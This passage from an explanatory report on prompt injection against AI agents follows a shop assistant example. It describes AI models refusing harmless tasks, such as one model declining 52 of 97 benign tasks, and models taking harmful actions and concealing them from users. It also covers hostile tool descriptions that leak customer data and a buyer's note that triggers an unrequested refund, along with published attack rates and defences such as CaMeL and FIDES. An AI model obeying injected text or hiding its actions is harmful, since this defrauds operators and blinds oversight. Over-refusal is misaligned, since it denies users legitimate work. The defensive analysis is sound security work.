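Across all three kinds of context, these models chose the attacker's tool in 56 to 92 per cent of cases. Jia and colleagues also adapted ToolHijacker for the same task. When the target was the list of tools, agents chose ToolHijacker's tool 69 per cent of the time, but the arguments contained only 29 per cent of the tool names. The corresponding figures for ContextLeak were 86 and 65 per cent. Getting an agent to choose a tool and controlling the arguments it passes are therefore separate problems for an attacker, and tool choice and arguments are also separate sources of error in ordinary use.

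The attack also worked on a commercial product, though less often. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 20 tools, chose the hostile tool in 22 of 100 cases, and the leaked text was again close to the original. With 100 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 31 per cent.

Jia and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow tool descriptions more faithfully, but the results support this only weakly. GPT-5.1 leaked about as often as GPT-4.1 in the table, and the lower rate for Claude Code came from a test with many more competing tools, which also makes the attack harder.

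At the shop, the hostile tool might be a parcel tracker. The customer asks where the mugs are, and the model sends the tracker the parcel number along with the conversation, including the customer's address and the last four digits of the card. If the tracker returns the correct location, the customer gets a good answer and the log records a success. The leak is visible only in the call's arguments, where a field that needs a short parcel number contains several paragraphs.

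Checking a tool only before installing it may not be enough. Shi and colleagues point out that the operator of a tool server can change a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. The change would look like any other interface drift in the harness.

### A hostile note in an order record

It is much easier to get text into a tool result than to get a tool into the shop's listing. Suppose the shop lets buyers type a delivery note at checkout, and `find_order` returns the note with the rest of the record:

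```json
{
  "order_id": "B-2307",
  "item": "mug",
  "quantity": 20,
  "unit_price_eur": 8.00,
  "card_last4": "5521",
  "delivery_note": "(whatever the buyer typed)"
}
```

The shop's staff use a version of the assistant that can look up any order. In an example of indirect prompt injection, an employee asks it which orders are running late. One of them is B-2307, whose buyer has written a note that looks like an instruction from the accounts department to refund the order in full. The model converts 160 euros to 176 dollars, calls `issue_refund` for 20 mugs and that amount, and then gives the employee a correct list of late orders.

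The call passes every check described so far. It satisfies the schema, the exchange rate is fresh, 20 × 8 × 1.10 is 176, and card 5521 paid for the order. The values are all correct, so comparing them with the shop's records won't reveal the fraud. The call is fraudulent because nobody entitled to a refund asked for one. A developer can see this by reading the employee's message next to the calls, and can confirm that the note caused the call by rerunning the task with and without the note.

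The employee may be able to stop the refund if the assistant mentions it in its reply. If the reply lists only the late orders, the shop may not notice the refund until it checks its accounts.

### The Gray Swan competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of such attacks, a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan with $40,000 in prizes. An attack counted as successful only if it stayed hidden. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2 per cent) succeeded.

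The 41 scenarios had the model use ordinary tools, write software or operate a computer through its screen. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant controlled the text of a marketing email and had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the model had taken the harmful action, and a language model then judged whether the reply concealed it.

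Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding four trial scenarios, participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37. The average success rate was highest, at 4.8 per cent, in scenarios where the model calls ordinary tools, the ones most like the shop's. It was 3.1 per cent for operating a computer and 2.5 per cent for writing software.

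#### What the rates put a limit on

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks because the rules favored the attackers. Participants could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text appeared, knew exactly which call they had to cause, and could be certain that the model would read their text. The buyer of order B-2307 would have to guess what the refund tool does, whether any employee will look up the order, and what else the model will be doing at the time. A wrong guess about any of these could make the attack fail.

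The bound doesn't cover attacks that develop over several turns, because participants could put text in only one place and couldn't change that text in response to what the model did.

Even in a single turn, an attacker could exceed these averages, because they include beginners' attempts and a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The rates are also lower because they count a harmful action only if the model's reply met the concealment criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its reply met the criteria in roughly half of those. For Opus 4.5, the published rates imply a harmful action in about 2 per cent of attempts, with concealment in about a quarter of those. A fraudulent refund costs the shop money whether or not the assistant mentions it, so the harmful-action rates are the relevant ones.

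#### Transfer between models

The organisers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Only 2.5 per cent worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 53 per cent on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model.

Attacks that had beaten a robust model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 sampled attacks from Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks from Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1 per cent worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing models would therefore give the shop little protection against an attacker who has beaten the strongest one.

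Attackers can practise on open models. ContextLeak's descriptions came from training against a small open model, and they still worked on GPT-5.1. Automatic training over many simulated users may find more general wording than a person would by trying to beat one weak model.

Some attacks also worked across many tasks. One participant's template, with small changes in wording, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A buyer who obtained such a template wouldn't need much skill to adapt it to a delivery note.

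#### Capability and resistance

A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. Attacks succeeded slightly less often on more capable models on average, but with only 13 models this could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 per cent on the science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time on Gemini and 4.8 per cent on Kimi.

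Attacks succeeded less often against the larger Claude models, with success rates of 0.5 per cent for Opus 4.5, 1.0 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 per cent for Haiku 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods matter more than the model's ability.

### Attacks during longer tasks

Nguyen and colleagues released INFUSE in October 2026 to test agents on whole jobs rather than single turns. In its 40 tasks, such as repairing a program or setting up a server, an agent types commands into a real but isolated computer. The researchers wrote 56 attacks, with aims such as stealing passwords or creating a new administrator account, and placed them in file names, file contents, settings, archives and command output.

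The tests covered 19 models and 26,220 runs, without any added defence. A language model judged that the planted text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions in 19.6 per cent of runs, averaged across models. A program that looked for concrete evidence, such as a stolen file or a changed password, found it in 15.4 per cent. People who checked a sample found that the language model judge tended to miss successful attacks.

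These averages are several times higher than the competition's, but that doesn't prove that longer tasks are riskier. INFUSE counts attacks even when the agent's reply reveals them, includes many small open models and gives the agent free use of a command line. The competition's rate also includes many failed experiments by its participants. Within INFUSE, models that normally took more steps tended to fall for more attacks, with a correlation of about 0.5. But among runs of the same model, attacks were no more likely to succeed in longer runs.

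The judge's figures for individual models range from 3.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9 per cent for the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Sonnet's result is misleading because a spending limit cut many of its runs short. The program found evidence of a successful attack in 11.4 per cent of Sonnet's runs, more than three times the judge's figure. Ability was again only weakly related to resistance, with a correlation of −0.28 between attack rates and scores on a general knowledge test.

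An operator who checks only whether the user's task was completed will miss most of these attacks, and GPT-5 is the most worrying case. The judge found that attacks influenced it in 26.3 per cent of runs, yet it completed the user's task in 94.3 per cent of the runs under attack. No model openly refused more than 1 per cent of the time.

The harness also affects whether an attack succeeds. The researchers took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in their simple harness and repeated them in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. The attack worked again in 102 of them, or 22.4 per cent. Part of the drop is probably chance, since a successful attack doesn't always work a second time even under identical conditions. Still, attack success rates in one harness are a poor estimate of the rates in another, so developers using a different harness would have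 to measure their own.

### Figures from system cards

Some developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 gives results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks selected because they had worked on several models. A single attack against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the same card gives rates of 3.1 and 20.0 per cent.

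Gray Swan had enlarged the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks by the time Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026.

| Model | 1 attempt (%) | 10 attempts (%) | 15 attempts (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

Among models from companies other than Anthropic, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, at 9.2 per cent within 15 attempts. Most others were between 24 and 53 per cent. Gray Swan ran these tests, but all the comparisons come from Anthropic's documents, and the other companies' models may have had different safeguards.

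The 15-attempt rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0 per cent in the first card to 4.8 per cent in the second. The second test included some new attacks, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered some of the requests that Anthropic's safety filters had stopped. A published rate therefore depends on the attacks and the configuration as well as the model.

The success rate also depends on the type of task. With 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1 per cent of the time when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3 per cent when it wrote software and 0.0 per cent when it called ordinary tools. The last figure is encouraging for the shop, whose assistant only calls tools.

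#### Attackers who train on the target

Those attacks were all written in advance, but Anthropic's card also includes tests with Shade, an automatic attacker from Gray Swan that improves through practice. Shade trained on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then made 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against newer models. The second version of Shade trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the results with thinking switched on and no special protection against injection.

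| Model | First version: successful attempts (%) | Scenarios beaten | Second version: successful attempts (%) | Scenarios beaten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26 | 31 of 40 | 56.87 | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68 | 27 of 40 | 90.93 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3 | 7 of 40 | 19.47 | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the first version of the attacker and much worse against the second, so a low rate of successful attacks by one attacker is weak evidence of a low rate by another. The figures for Fable 5.1 also include answers from Opus 4.8, its fallback model. All the successful attacks by the second version came from Opus 4.8's answers, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

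Anthropic considers this test highly permissive, because real attackers usually can't practise on the system they plan to attack, and repeated attempts may expose them. This argument is fair for the shop's private assistant but weaker for a widely sold product, since an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it, as ContextLeak's attacker does.

The tables in these documents are worth reading as well as the summaries. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises the card for reporting weaker resistance to prompt injection beneath a reassuring headline. The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews the prompt injection section of that model's card.

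### How small rates grow

As before, if independent attempts each succeed with probability a, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a 0.4 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 6 per cent after 15 attempts, 50 per cent after 173 and 98 per cent after 1,000. The published figures for Opus 4.5, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and for Opus 4.6, from VentureBeat, show how well this calculation works in practice.

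| Model and test | One attempt (%) | Number of attempts | Formula (%) | Reported (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 5, enlarged benchmark | 0.4 | 15 | 6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first benchmark | 3.1 | 15 | 38 | 20.0 |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7 | 10 | 38 | 33.6 |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7 | 100 | 99 | 63 |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer by screen | 17.8 | 200 | over 99.9 | 78.6 |

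The formula overestimates the risk every time, and the gap for Opus 4.5 is much wider at 100 attempts than at 10. This is probably because scenarios differ in difficulty, so repeated failures are evidence that a scenario is a hard one. Suppose an attack never works in 90 out of 100 scenarios and works half the time in the other 10. The average success rate for one attempt is 5 per cent, so the formula predicts a 40 per cent chance of success within ten attempts. The true figure is about 10 per cent, because the attacker will almost certainly beat the ten weak scenarios and never beat the rest.

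The formula would instead underestimate the risk from an attacker who learns from failures, because the chance of success rises from one attempt to the next. In the competition, successes against each model accumulated at a fairly steady rate over thousands of attempts. For several models the rate rose partway through, possibly because participants had found an effective approach and were reusing it.

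The expected number of successes is easier to estimate, because the attempts don't have to be independent. If 1,000 hostile notes reach the shop's assistant and the average success rate is 0.4 per cent, the shop should expect about four fraudulent refunds. All of them may come from one effective note that the attacker copied into several orders.

An attacker can also get many attempts from a single note. The text in order B-2307 stays in the record, and the model rereads it each morning that the order is late. The wording and the task stay the same, so only the random variation in the model's output differs, and the formula should be fairly accurate if a is that note's success rate. A note that works on 2 per cent of readings has a 45 per cent chance of causing at least one refund within 30 mornings. The shop should therefore estimate its exposure from how often the model reads text written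 by outsiders, and not only from how many outsiders have written to it.

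## Limiting what hostile text can do

The delivery note in order B-2307 could trigger a refund because the model that read it could also call `issue_refund`. The model's developer can train it to disregard such notes, and the shop can add a filter that looks for them. Training and filtering cannot rule out an attack completely, but the shop can do so by changing the harness so that a payment never depends on what a buyer typed.

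| Defence | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to rank sources of instructions | New attacks resemble those in training | Nothing about any one attack, though fewer succeed |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | The filter recognises attacks that the model would miss | Nothing about any one attack, though fewer succeed |
| Restricting calls in the harness | The harness knows where each value came from, and its rules are right | A forbidden call never runs, whatever the model writes |

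### Ranking the sources of instructions

Models can learn an instruction hierarchy, an order of priority among the sources of text in their context. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists system and developer instructions first, then the user's, then tool results. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) dates this training method to 2024, when researchers showed that training models on invented conflicts between sources made them handle such conflicts better.

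The hostile note doesn't contradict the employee, who asked only for a list of late orders. So the model also has to learn that text in a tool result can't start a new task, even if no higher-priority instruction forbids it.

OpenAI trains models to resist hostile text by having another model attack them. The attacker earns a reward when text it has planted makes the defender misbehave. The defender earns a reward for resisting and for finishing the user's original task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. Wallace and colleagues used the attacker to train GPT-5.6, which they call OpenAI's most robust model so far, but they say robustness "remains far from solved".

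Recent models resist hostile text far better than older ones. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 attacks on each of five models with no other defence in place. The attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time on GPT-4.1 and 24.6 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5 per cent on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. These were fixed attacks from a public benchmark, so GPT-5.5's result is weak evidence of how it would handle an attacker who adapts.

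Fable 5 also refused 52 of the benchmark's 97 harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the test environment with attacks, in which case it might refuse less often in a real shop. Open models may be worse at prioritizing conflicting instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a benchmark on which open models scored roughly half as well with conflicting instructions as with consistent ones.

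### Filtering inputs and outputs

A filter can delete suspicious instructions from a tool result before the model reads it. Other methods leave the text in place and either mark it as untrusted or repeat the user's request after it. None of these methods requires retraining the model.

The filter is often a language model itself, so an attacker can try to fool it too. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks but, on another benchmark, missed 69 per cent of attacks.

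Output filters check what the model is about to send, and some can be ordinary code. For instance, a length limit on the parcel tracker's number field would stop the model from putting a whole conversation in it, though a short secret would still fit.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, including special prompts, extra training and filters. Attacks had succeeded close to zero per cent of the time in the original evaluations of most of these defences. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. For two prompting defences, the success rate rose from about 1 per cent with a fixed set of attacks to more than 95 per cent with adaptive ones.

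The original tests measured resistance to attacks written before the defence existed. Nasr and colleagues argue that a convincing test needs attackers who know how the defence works, can adapt their approach and have plenty of computing power. Their attackers had more knowledge of the defence, more ability to adapt and more computing power than a buyer typing a delivery note, so the 90 per cent figure does not predict what would happen at the shop. But it does mean that a near-zero success rate for a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence of safety.

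Some testing has since moved towards live attackers. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated its public competition several times during 2026 and added a bounty for attacks on agents in the harnesses that companies sell.

Restrictions in the harness need the same kind of test, but Narisetty and colleagues warn that few have had one. They tested Progent this way, which checks every tool call against a set of permissions. With a small Qwen model, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. An attack written with Progent in mind did no better, succeeding 2.6 per cent of the time. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one weak model and one hand-written attack.

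### Restricting what a call can do

The simplest restriction is to withhold tools that a request doesn't need. An employee's request for late orders needs `find_order` but not `issue_refund`, so the harness can leave out the refund tool. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested a version in which the model chose its tools before reading any outside data. Successful attacks on GPT-4o fell from 152 to 20.

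*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees, illustrated here with examples from the shop.

| Design | How the shop could use it | What an attacker can still do |
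|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu, such as "show last order", and never sees the result | Very little through tool results, but the assistant can do only what is on the menu |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its calls before it reads any order | Change the values that go into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each note and answers only "gift" or "not a gift" | Falsify the answer for their own note |
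| Dual model | One model plans and calls tools, and another reads notes but has no tools | Falsify a value that the reader extracts |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a whole program, which then runs on the data | Falsify a value that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the customer's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, when the model still sees the message |

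### How CaMeL works

CaMeL combines the dual-model design with a written program and labels the data. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison, who proposed the dual-model design in 2023, explains CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

Suppose an employee writes, "Refund the mugs that the buyer of B-2307 reports as broken."

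1. **Planning.** The first model sees only this request and the tool listing. It writes a program without having seen the order:

```python
order = find_order("B-2307")
broken = ask_reader(
    "How many mugs does the buyer report as broken?",
    order.delivery_note, output=int)
usd = convert_currency(broken * order.unit_price_eur)
issue_refund(order.order_id, broken, usd, order.card_last4)
```

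2. **Running the program.** Ordinary software in the harness runs each line and keeps the results in variables. The planning model never sees their contents.
3. **Reading untrusted text.** A second model reads the note and has to return a whole number. It has no tools, so an instruction to refund every order gives it nothing to call.
4. **Labelling.** The harness records where each value came from and who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their labels. The buyer wrote the note, so `broken` has an "untrusted" label, and so does `usd`. The order number and the card digits come from the shop's own records.
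5. **Checking.** Before each call, the harness compares the labels with a rule for that tool. The shop's rule might be that `issue_refund` accepts a quantity or an amount only from trusted sources. Here both are untrusted, so the harness stops and asks the employee.

The labels matter because the reader can still return false answers when the two models are separated. In Willison's example, an assistant has to find Bob's email address in some notes and send Bob a document. An attacker who can alter the notes can make the reader return a different address, even though they can't add a step to the plan.

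#### The hostile note

For the employee who only wants a list of late orders, the plan contains a call to `find_order` and a request to the reader for a summary. The note can't add a call to `issue_refund`, so the attack fails before the labels matter. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, sorted 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack and found that in 97 of them, the attack needed calls that would never appear in the plan for the user's task.

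The refund request is more dangerous because its plan already includes a payment. Suppose two mugs arrived broken and the buyer writes that all twenty did. The reader returns 20, and the refund becomes $176 instead of $17.60. Every call was in the plan, and 20 is a whole number, as required. The harness stops the payment if the shop has set the label rule, but lets it through if the shop has allowed amounts from delivery notes, perhaps because employees complained about the interruptions.

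A false claim in the note is enough for this to work, even without an instruction. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose plans can declare certain outside data trustworthy. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attempts, both on a task that told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified. CaMeL's own evaluation had excluded the same case from the attacks CaMeL was meant to stop.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that this problem may be unavoidable. An attacker can always invent circumstances in which a forbidden action looks legitimate, and rules strict enough to prevent this will also block honest requests. For example, a shop that ignored every claim in a delivery note would cheat customers whose mugs really had broken. The argument is a good reason to doubt that any filter or label can show whether such claims are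 true, though evidence from outside the note, such as a photograph or a returned parcel, sometimes can.

#### Other gaps

A plan can contain a choice, such as refunding the order if the buyer reports damage and doing nothing otherwise. The buyer's note then determines which branch runs. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) distinguishes keeping an agent to its approved plan from keeping the outcome within what the user authorised, and points out that checking each request doesn't establish that the branch condition is true.

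Some plans also let the text being read control which tools are used. When asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, CaMeL once wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents could determine which one ran. Garby and colleagues found two successful attacks of this kind, both with the label rules switched off.

The note can also affect the summary of late orders. The reader might leave B-2307 off the list or add that the accounts department has approved its refund, and the employee might then issue the refund by hand. The shop should therefore take order numbers and dates directly from the record and show any text from a buyer as a quotation.

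Labels are only as reliable as the code that assigns them. If the shop marks everything from its own database as trusted, that includes the delivery note, so each field needs its own label. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL stopped tracking an untrusted value when a plan inserted it into a longer piece of text, and the harness then treated it as trusted.

CaMeL and FIDES both trust tool descriptions, so neither prevents a hostile parcel tracker's description from leading the planner to choose that tool. Labels that restrict who may read a value could still keep the customer's address from reaching the tracker. Both systems also trust the user's request, which is reasonable when the user is an employee but not when the user is a customer who wants money. The harness should limit a customer's session to that customer's own orders, regardless of the plan.

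The protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. If an orders agent puts the buyer's text into its message to a refunds agent, the refunds agent receives that text as a request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this without label rules. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent of the time when each agent ran CaMeL separately. None succeeded when the agents passed instructions and outside data through separate channels.

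### The cost in completed tasks

Most of these systems have published results on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. None of the kinds of attack it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

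Later tests found much larger losses in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL's published code, which stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on GPT-5.2 in the banking tasks, where it completed 32 of 48 runs with its label rules off and 18 with them on. *SPA* (2026) is a newer system that also plans first. Its completion rate fell from 53 to 29 per cent when its label checks were on, mostly because they rejected untrusted values as arguments.

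The label rules could add little security in the GPT-5.2 test because the fixed plan and the model's own resistance had already stopped 239 of 240 completed attacks. These were again fixed attacks, so the rules may help more against an attacker who knows the system.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison counts a task as failed if a rule blocks a call, even when a person would have approved it, while the undefended agent may make any call without asking. Commercial agents often do ask. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat in one popular code editor can read without approval but needs it for other calls. At the shop, a refund that waits for an employee's approval is delayed rather than failed, so the 29 per cent figures overstate the loss if someone is available to approve it.

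How much the fixed plan reduces task completion also depends on the model. In a test with industrial tasks and no label rules, CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The planner has to write code for results it hasn't seen, so tool descriptions must specify exactly what each tool returns, but the shop's current schemas describe only inputs.

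### FIDES and its successors

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes. When `find_order` returns a record, the model sees the trusted fields but only a variable name in place of the delivery note. The model can pass that variable to another tool, ask a separate model about it, or open it. Opening it marks the whole conversation as untrusted, and the harness then blocks consequential calls such as refunds.

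The separate model can be limited to a short answer. The question "Does this buyer ask for gift wrapping?" allows only yes or no, and one bit is too little to carry an instruction, so the harness may let the planner see the answer and still call other tools. But if the answer to "Did the mugs arrive broken?" decides whether the shop sends a refund, one false bit is enough to make that decision wrong. The shop should base its rules on what an answer can cause as well as on its length.

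FIDES stopped every real attack in AgentDojo when its rules were on. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed with GPT-4o and how many tasks in each setting have steps that depend on what the agent reads.

| Setting | No rules, ordinary agent (%) | Rules, ordinary agent (%) | Rules, FIDES (%) | Tasks that depend on data read (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
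| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 42.9 |

Hiding untrusted text helped in three of the four settings because the agent could keep working without opening it. In the travel setting, the rules blocked few calls, so FIDES gained little from hiding text, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

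Kolluri and colleagues improved on FIDES by giving the planner the rules, so that it can avoid steps that would need approval. Their system, Prudentia, needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals on AgentDojo. It can also have a person vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each call that follows, so an email with ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten. The person has to read the text carefully, though, because any instruction hidden in it then counts as trusted.

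*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks CaMeL's plan before any tool runs. One of its sample rules forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. Under this rule, CaMeLoT would reject the plan for the broken mugs and show the planner which path broke the rule. The planner could then write a new plan that takes the number from a staff inspection. CaMeL still checks amounts that are known only when the program runs.

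### Tasks that can't follow a fixed plan

An employee might ask the assistant to handle the requests in the notes from buyers whose orders are late. One buyer wants a new delivery address, another wants to cancel, and a third has a question about glazes. A planner that hasn't read the notes can't know which calls to make, and writing a branch for every possible request would allow text in the notes to determine which of all the tools is called. FIDES could open the notes, but it would then need approval for each change. To let the assistant do this job unsupervised, the shop has to rely largely on the model's own resistance to hostile text.

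The same is true of agents that run commands on a computer, where a single tool can do almost anything. In nearly all the combinations tested on the *INFUSE* benchmark, adding a CaMeL-style gate or Progent to such agents did not clearly reduce successful attacks. A model trained to resist injection did measurably better than the same model without that training. The gate results apply only to the versions adapted for the benchmark, and the CaMeL-style version was much simpler than the full system. The training method was one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, so it may help against ordinary attacks but still fail against a determined attacker.

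### Choosing a defence

The choice depends mainly on whether the shop can undo the action, how sensitive the data is, and whether the steps are known before the model reads anything. A well-trained model is worth having in every case because it adds no work for the shop.

| Task | Can the shop undo it? | Data | Steps known in advance? | Main defence | When a person confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
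| Compare mug suppliers on the web | Yes | Public | No | Trained model and filter, with no access to customer data | Not needed |
| List late orders | Yes | Private | Yes | Fixed plan without payment or messaging tools | Not needed |
| Refund a cancelled order | No | Private | Yes | Fixed plan, with every value from the shop's records | Above a set amount |
| Refund mugs that a buyer reports broken | No | Private | Yes | Fixed plan with labels | Every time, unless staff have inspected the mugs |
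| Deal with whatever buyers ask for in notes | Partly | Private | No | Trained model drafts the actions, and the harness holds them | Before each payment, change of address or outside message |

Sensitive data needs protection even when the assistant can't spend money, because nobody can take back a leaked address. If a task needs both private records and untrusted text, the harness should block messages to outsiders who aren't already allowed to read those records. A task with many unpredictable steps can sometimes be split between two sessions. One reads the notes and drafts a list of actions, and the other carries out only the actions an employee has approved.

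The shop can also make some actions easier to undo. If the refund system holds each payment for a day, an employee can cancel a fraudulent one after seeing it in a daily list. The shop may then be able to allow larger refunds without asking for confirmation.

Confirmation becomes less useful as the number of requests grows. Willison and Beurer-Kellner both warn that tired people approve things they shouldn't, so the harness should ask only when a rule can't decide. The harness should write the question itself, because a model that has read the note might describe the payment misleadingly. For order B-2307, the question could read: "Refund $176.00 to card 5521 for 20 mugs? The number 20 comes from the buyer's delivery note. No inspection on record."

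## From single calls to whole tasks

The refund for a dozen mugs took three calls. Suppose the shop finds that one batch of mugs has a faulty glaze, and an employee asks the assistant to refund all six buyers. The assistant needs one call to list the orders, three for each refund and one to file a summary, for a total of twenty. An assistant that rarely gets a single call wrong can still fail often on a task this long.

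Let s be the probability that a step is right. If s is the same at every step, an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, and nothing corrects an error once it has happened, then

probability that all n steps are right = sⁿ.

With s = 0.98, the single refund succeeds 94 per cent of the time and the twenty-call job 67 per cent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the job length n at which the chance of a perfect run drops to one half: n = ln 0.5 / ln s.

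| Steps that are right (%) | Twenty steps all right (%) | Steps before the chance drops to half |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 98 | 67 | 34 |
| 99 | 82 | 69 |
| 99.9 | 98 | 693 |

A small improvement on a test of single calls, from 98 to 99 per cent, doubles the length of task the assistant can manage.

The formula suits jobs where each step depends on the earlier ones. In the glaze job, a mistake in the list of orders could ruin the whole job, but a wrong amount in one refund doesn't affect the other five buyers.

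### Noticing and correcting errors

An assistant can also catch some of its mistakes. Let d be the share of errors it notices and r the share of noticed errors it puts right. The error that remains at each step is

(1 − s) × (1 − d × r).

The table sets d to Kraishan's detection rates of 91.3 per cent for explicit errors and 58.8 per cent for plausible wrong values, and to the 44 per cent that remains after a rough correction for unrelated complaints. The values of r are assumptions.

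| Errors noticed (%) | Twenty steps all right if r = 0.9 (%) | Twenty steps all right if r = 0.5 (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 67 | 67 |
| 44 | 78 | 73 |
| 58.8 | 83 | 75 |
| 91.3 | 93 | 80 |

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. Kraishan measured how agents react to faults in tool results, but the formula applies the same rates to every kind of error. A recovery rate of 0.9 is also generous, since agents in the experiments on wrong results often noticed a problem and then did nothing useful about it. If the assistant repairs only half of the errors it notices, better detection helps much less.

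Checking has a cost that this formula leaves out. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) adds two quantities, the share f of correct steps that a check wrongly flags and the share b of those false alarms in which the "correction" breaks a step that was fine. Checking then helps only if

(1 − s) × d × r > s × f × b.

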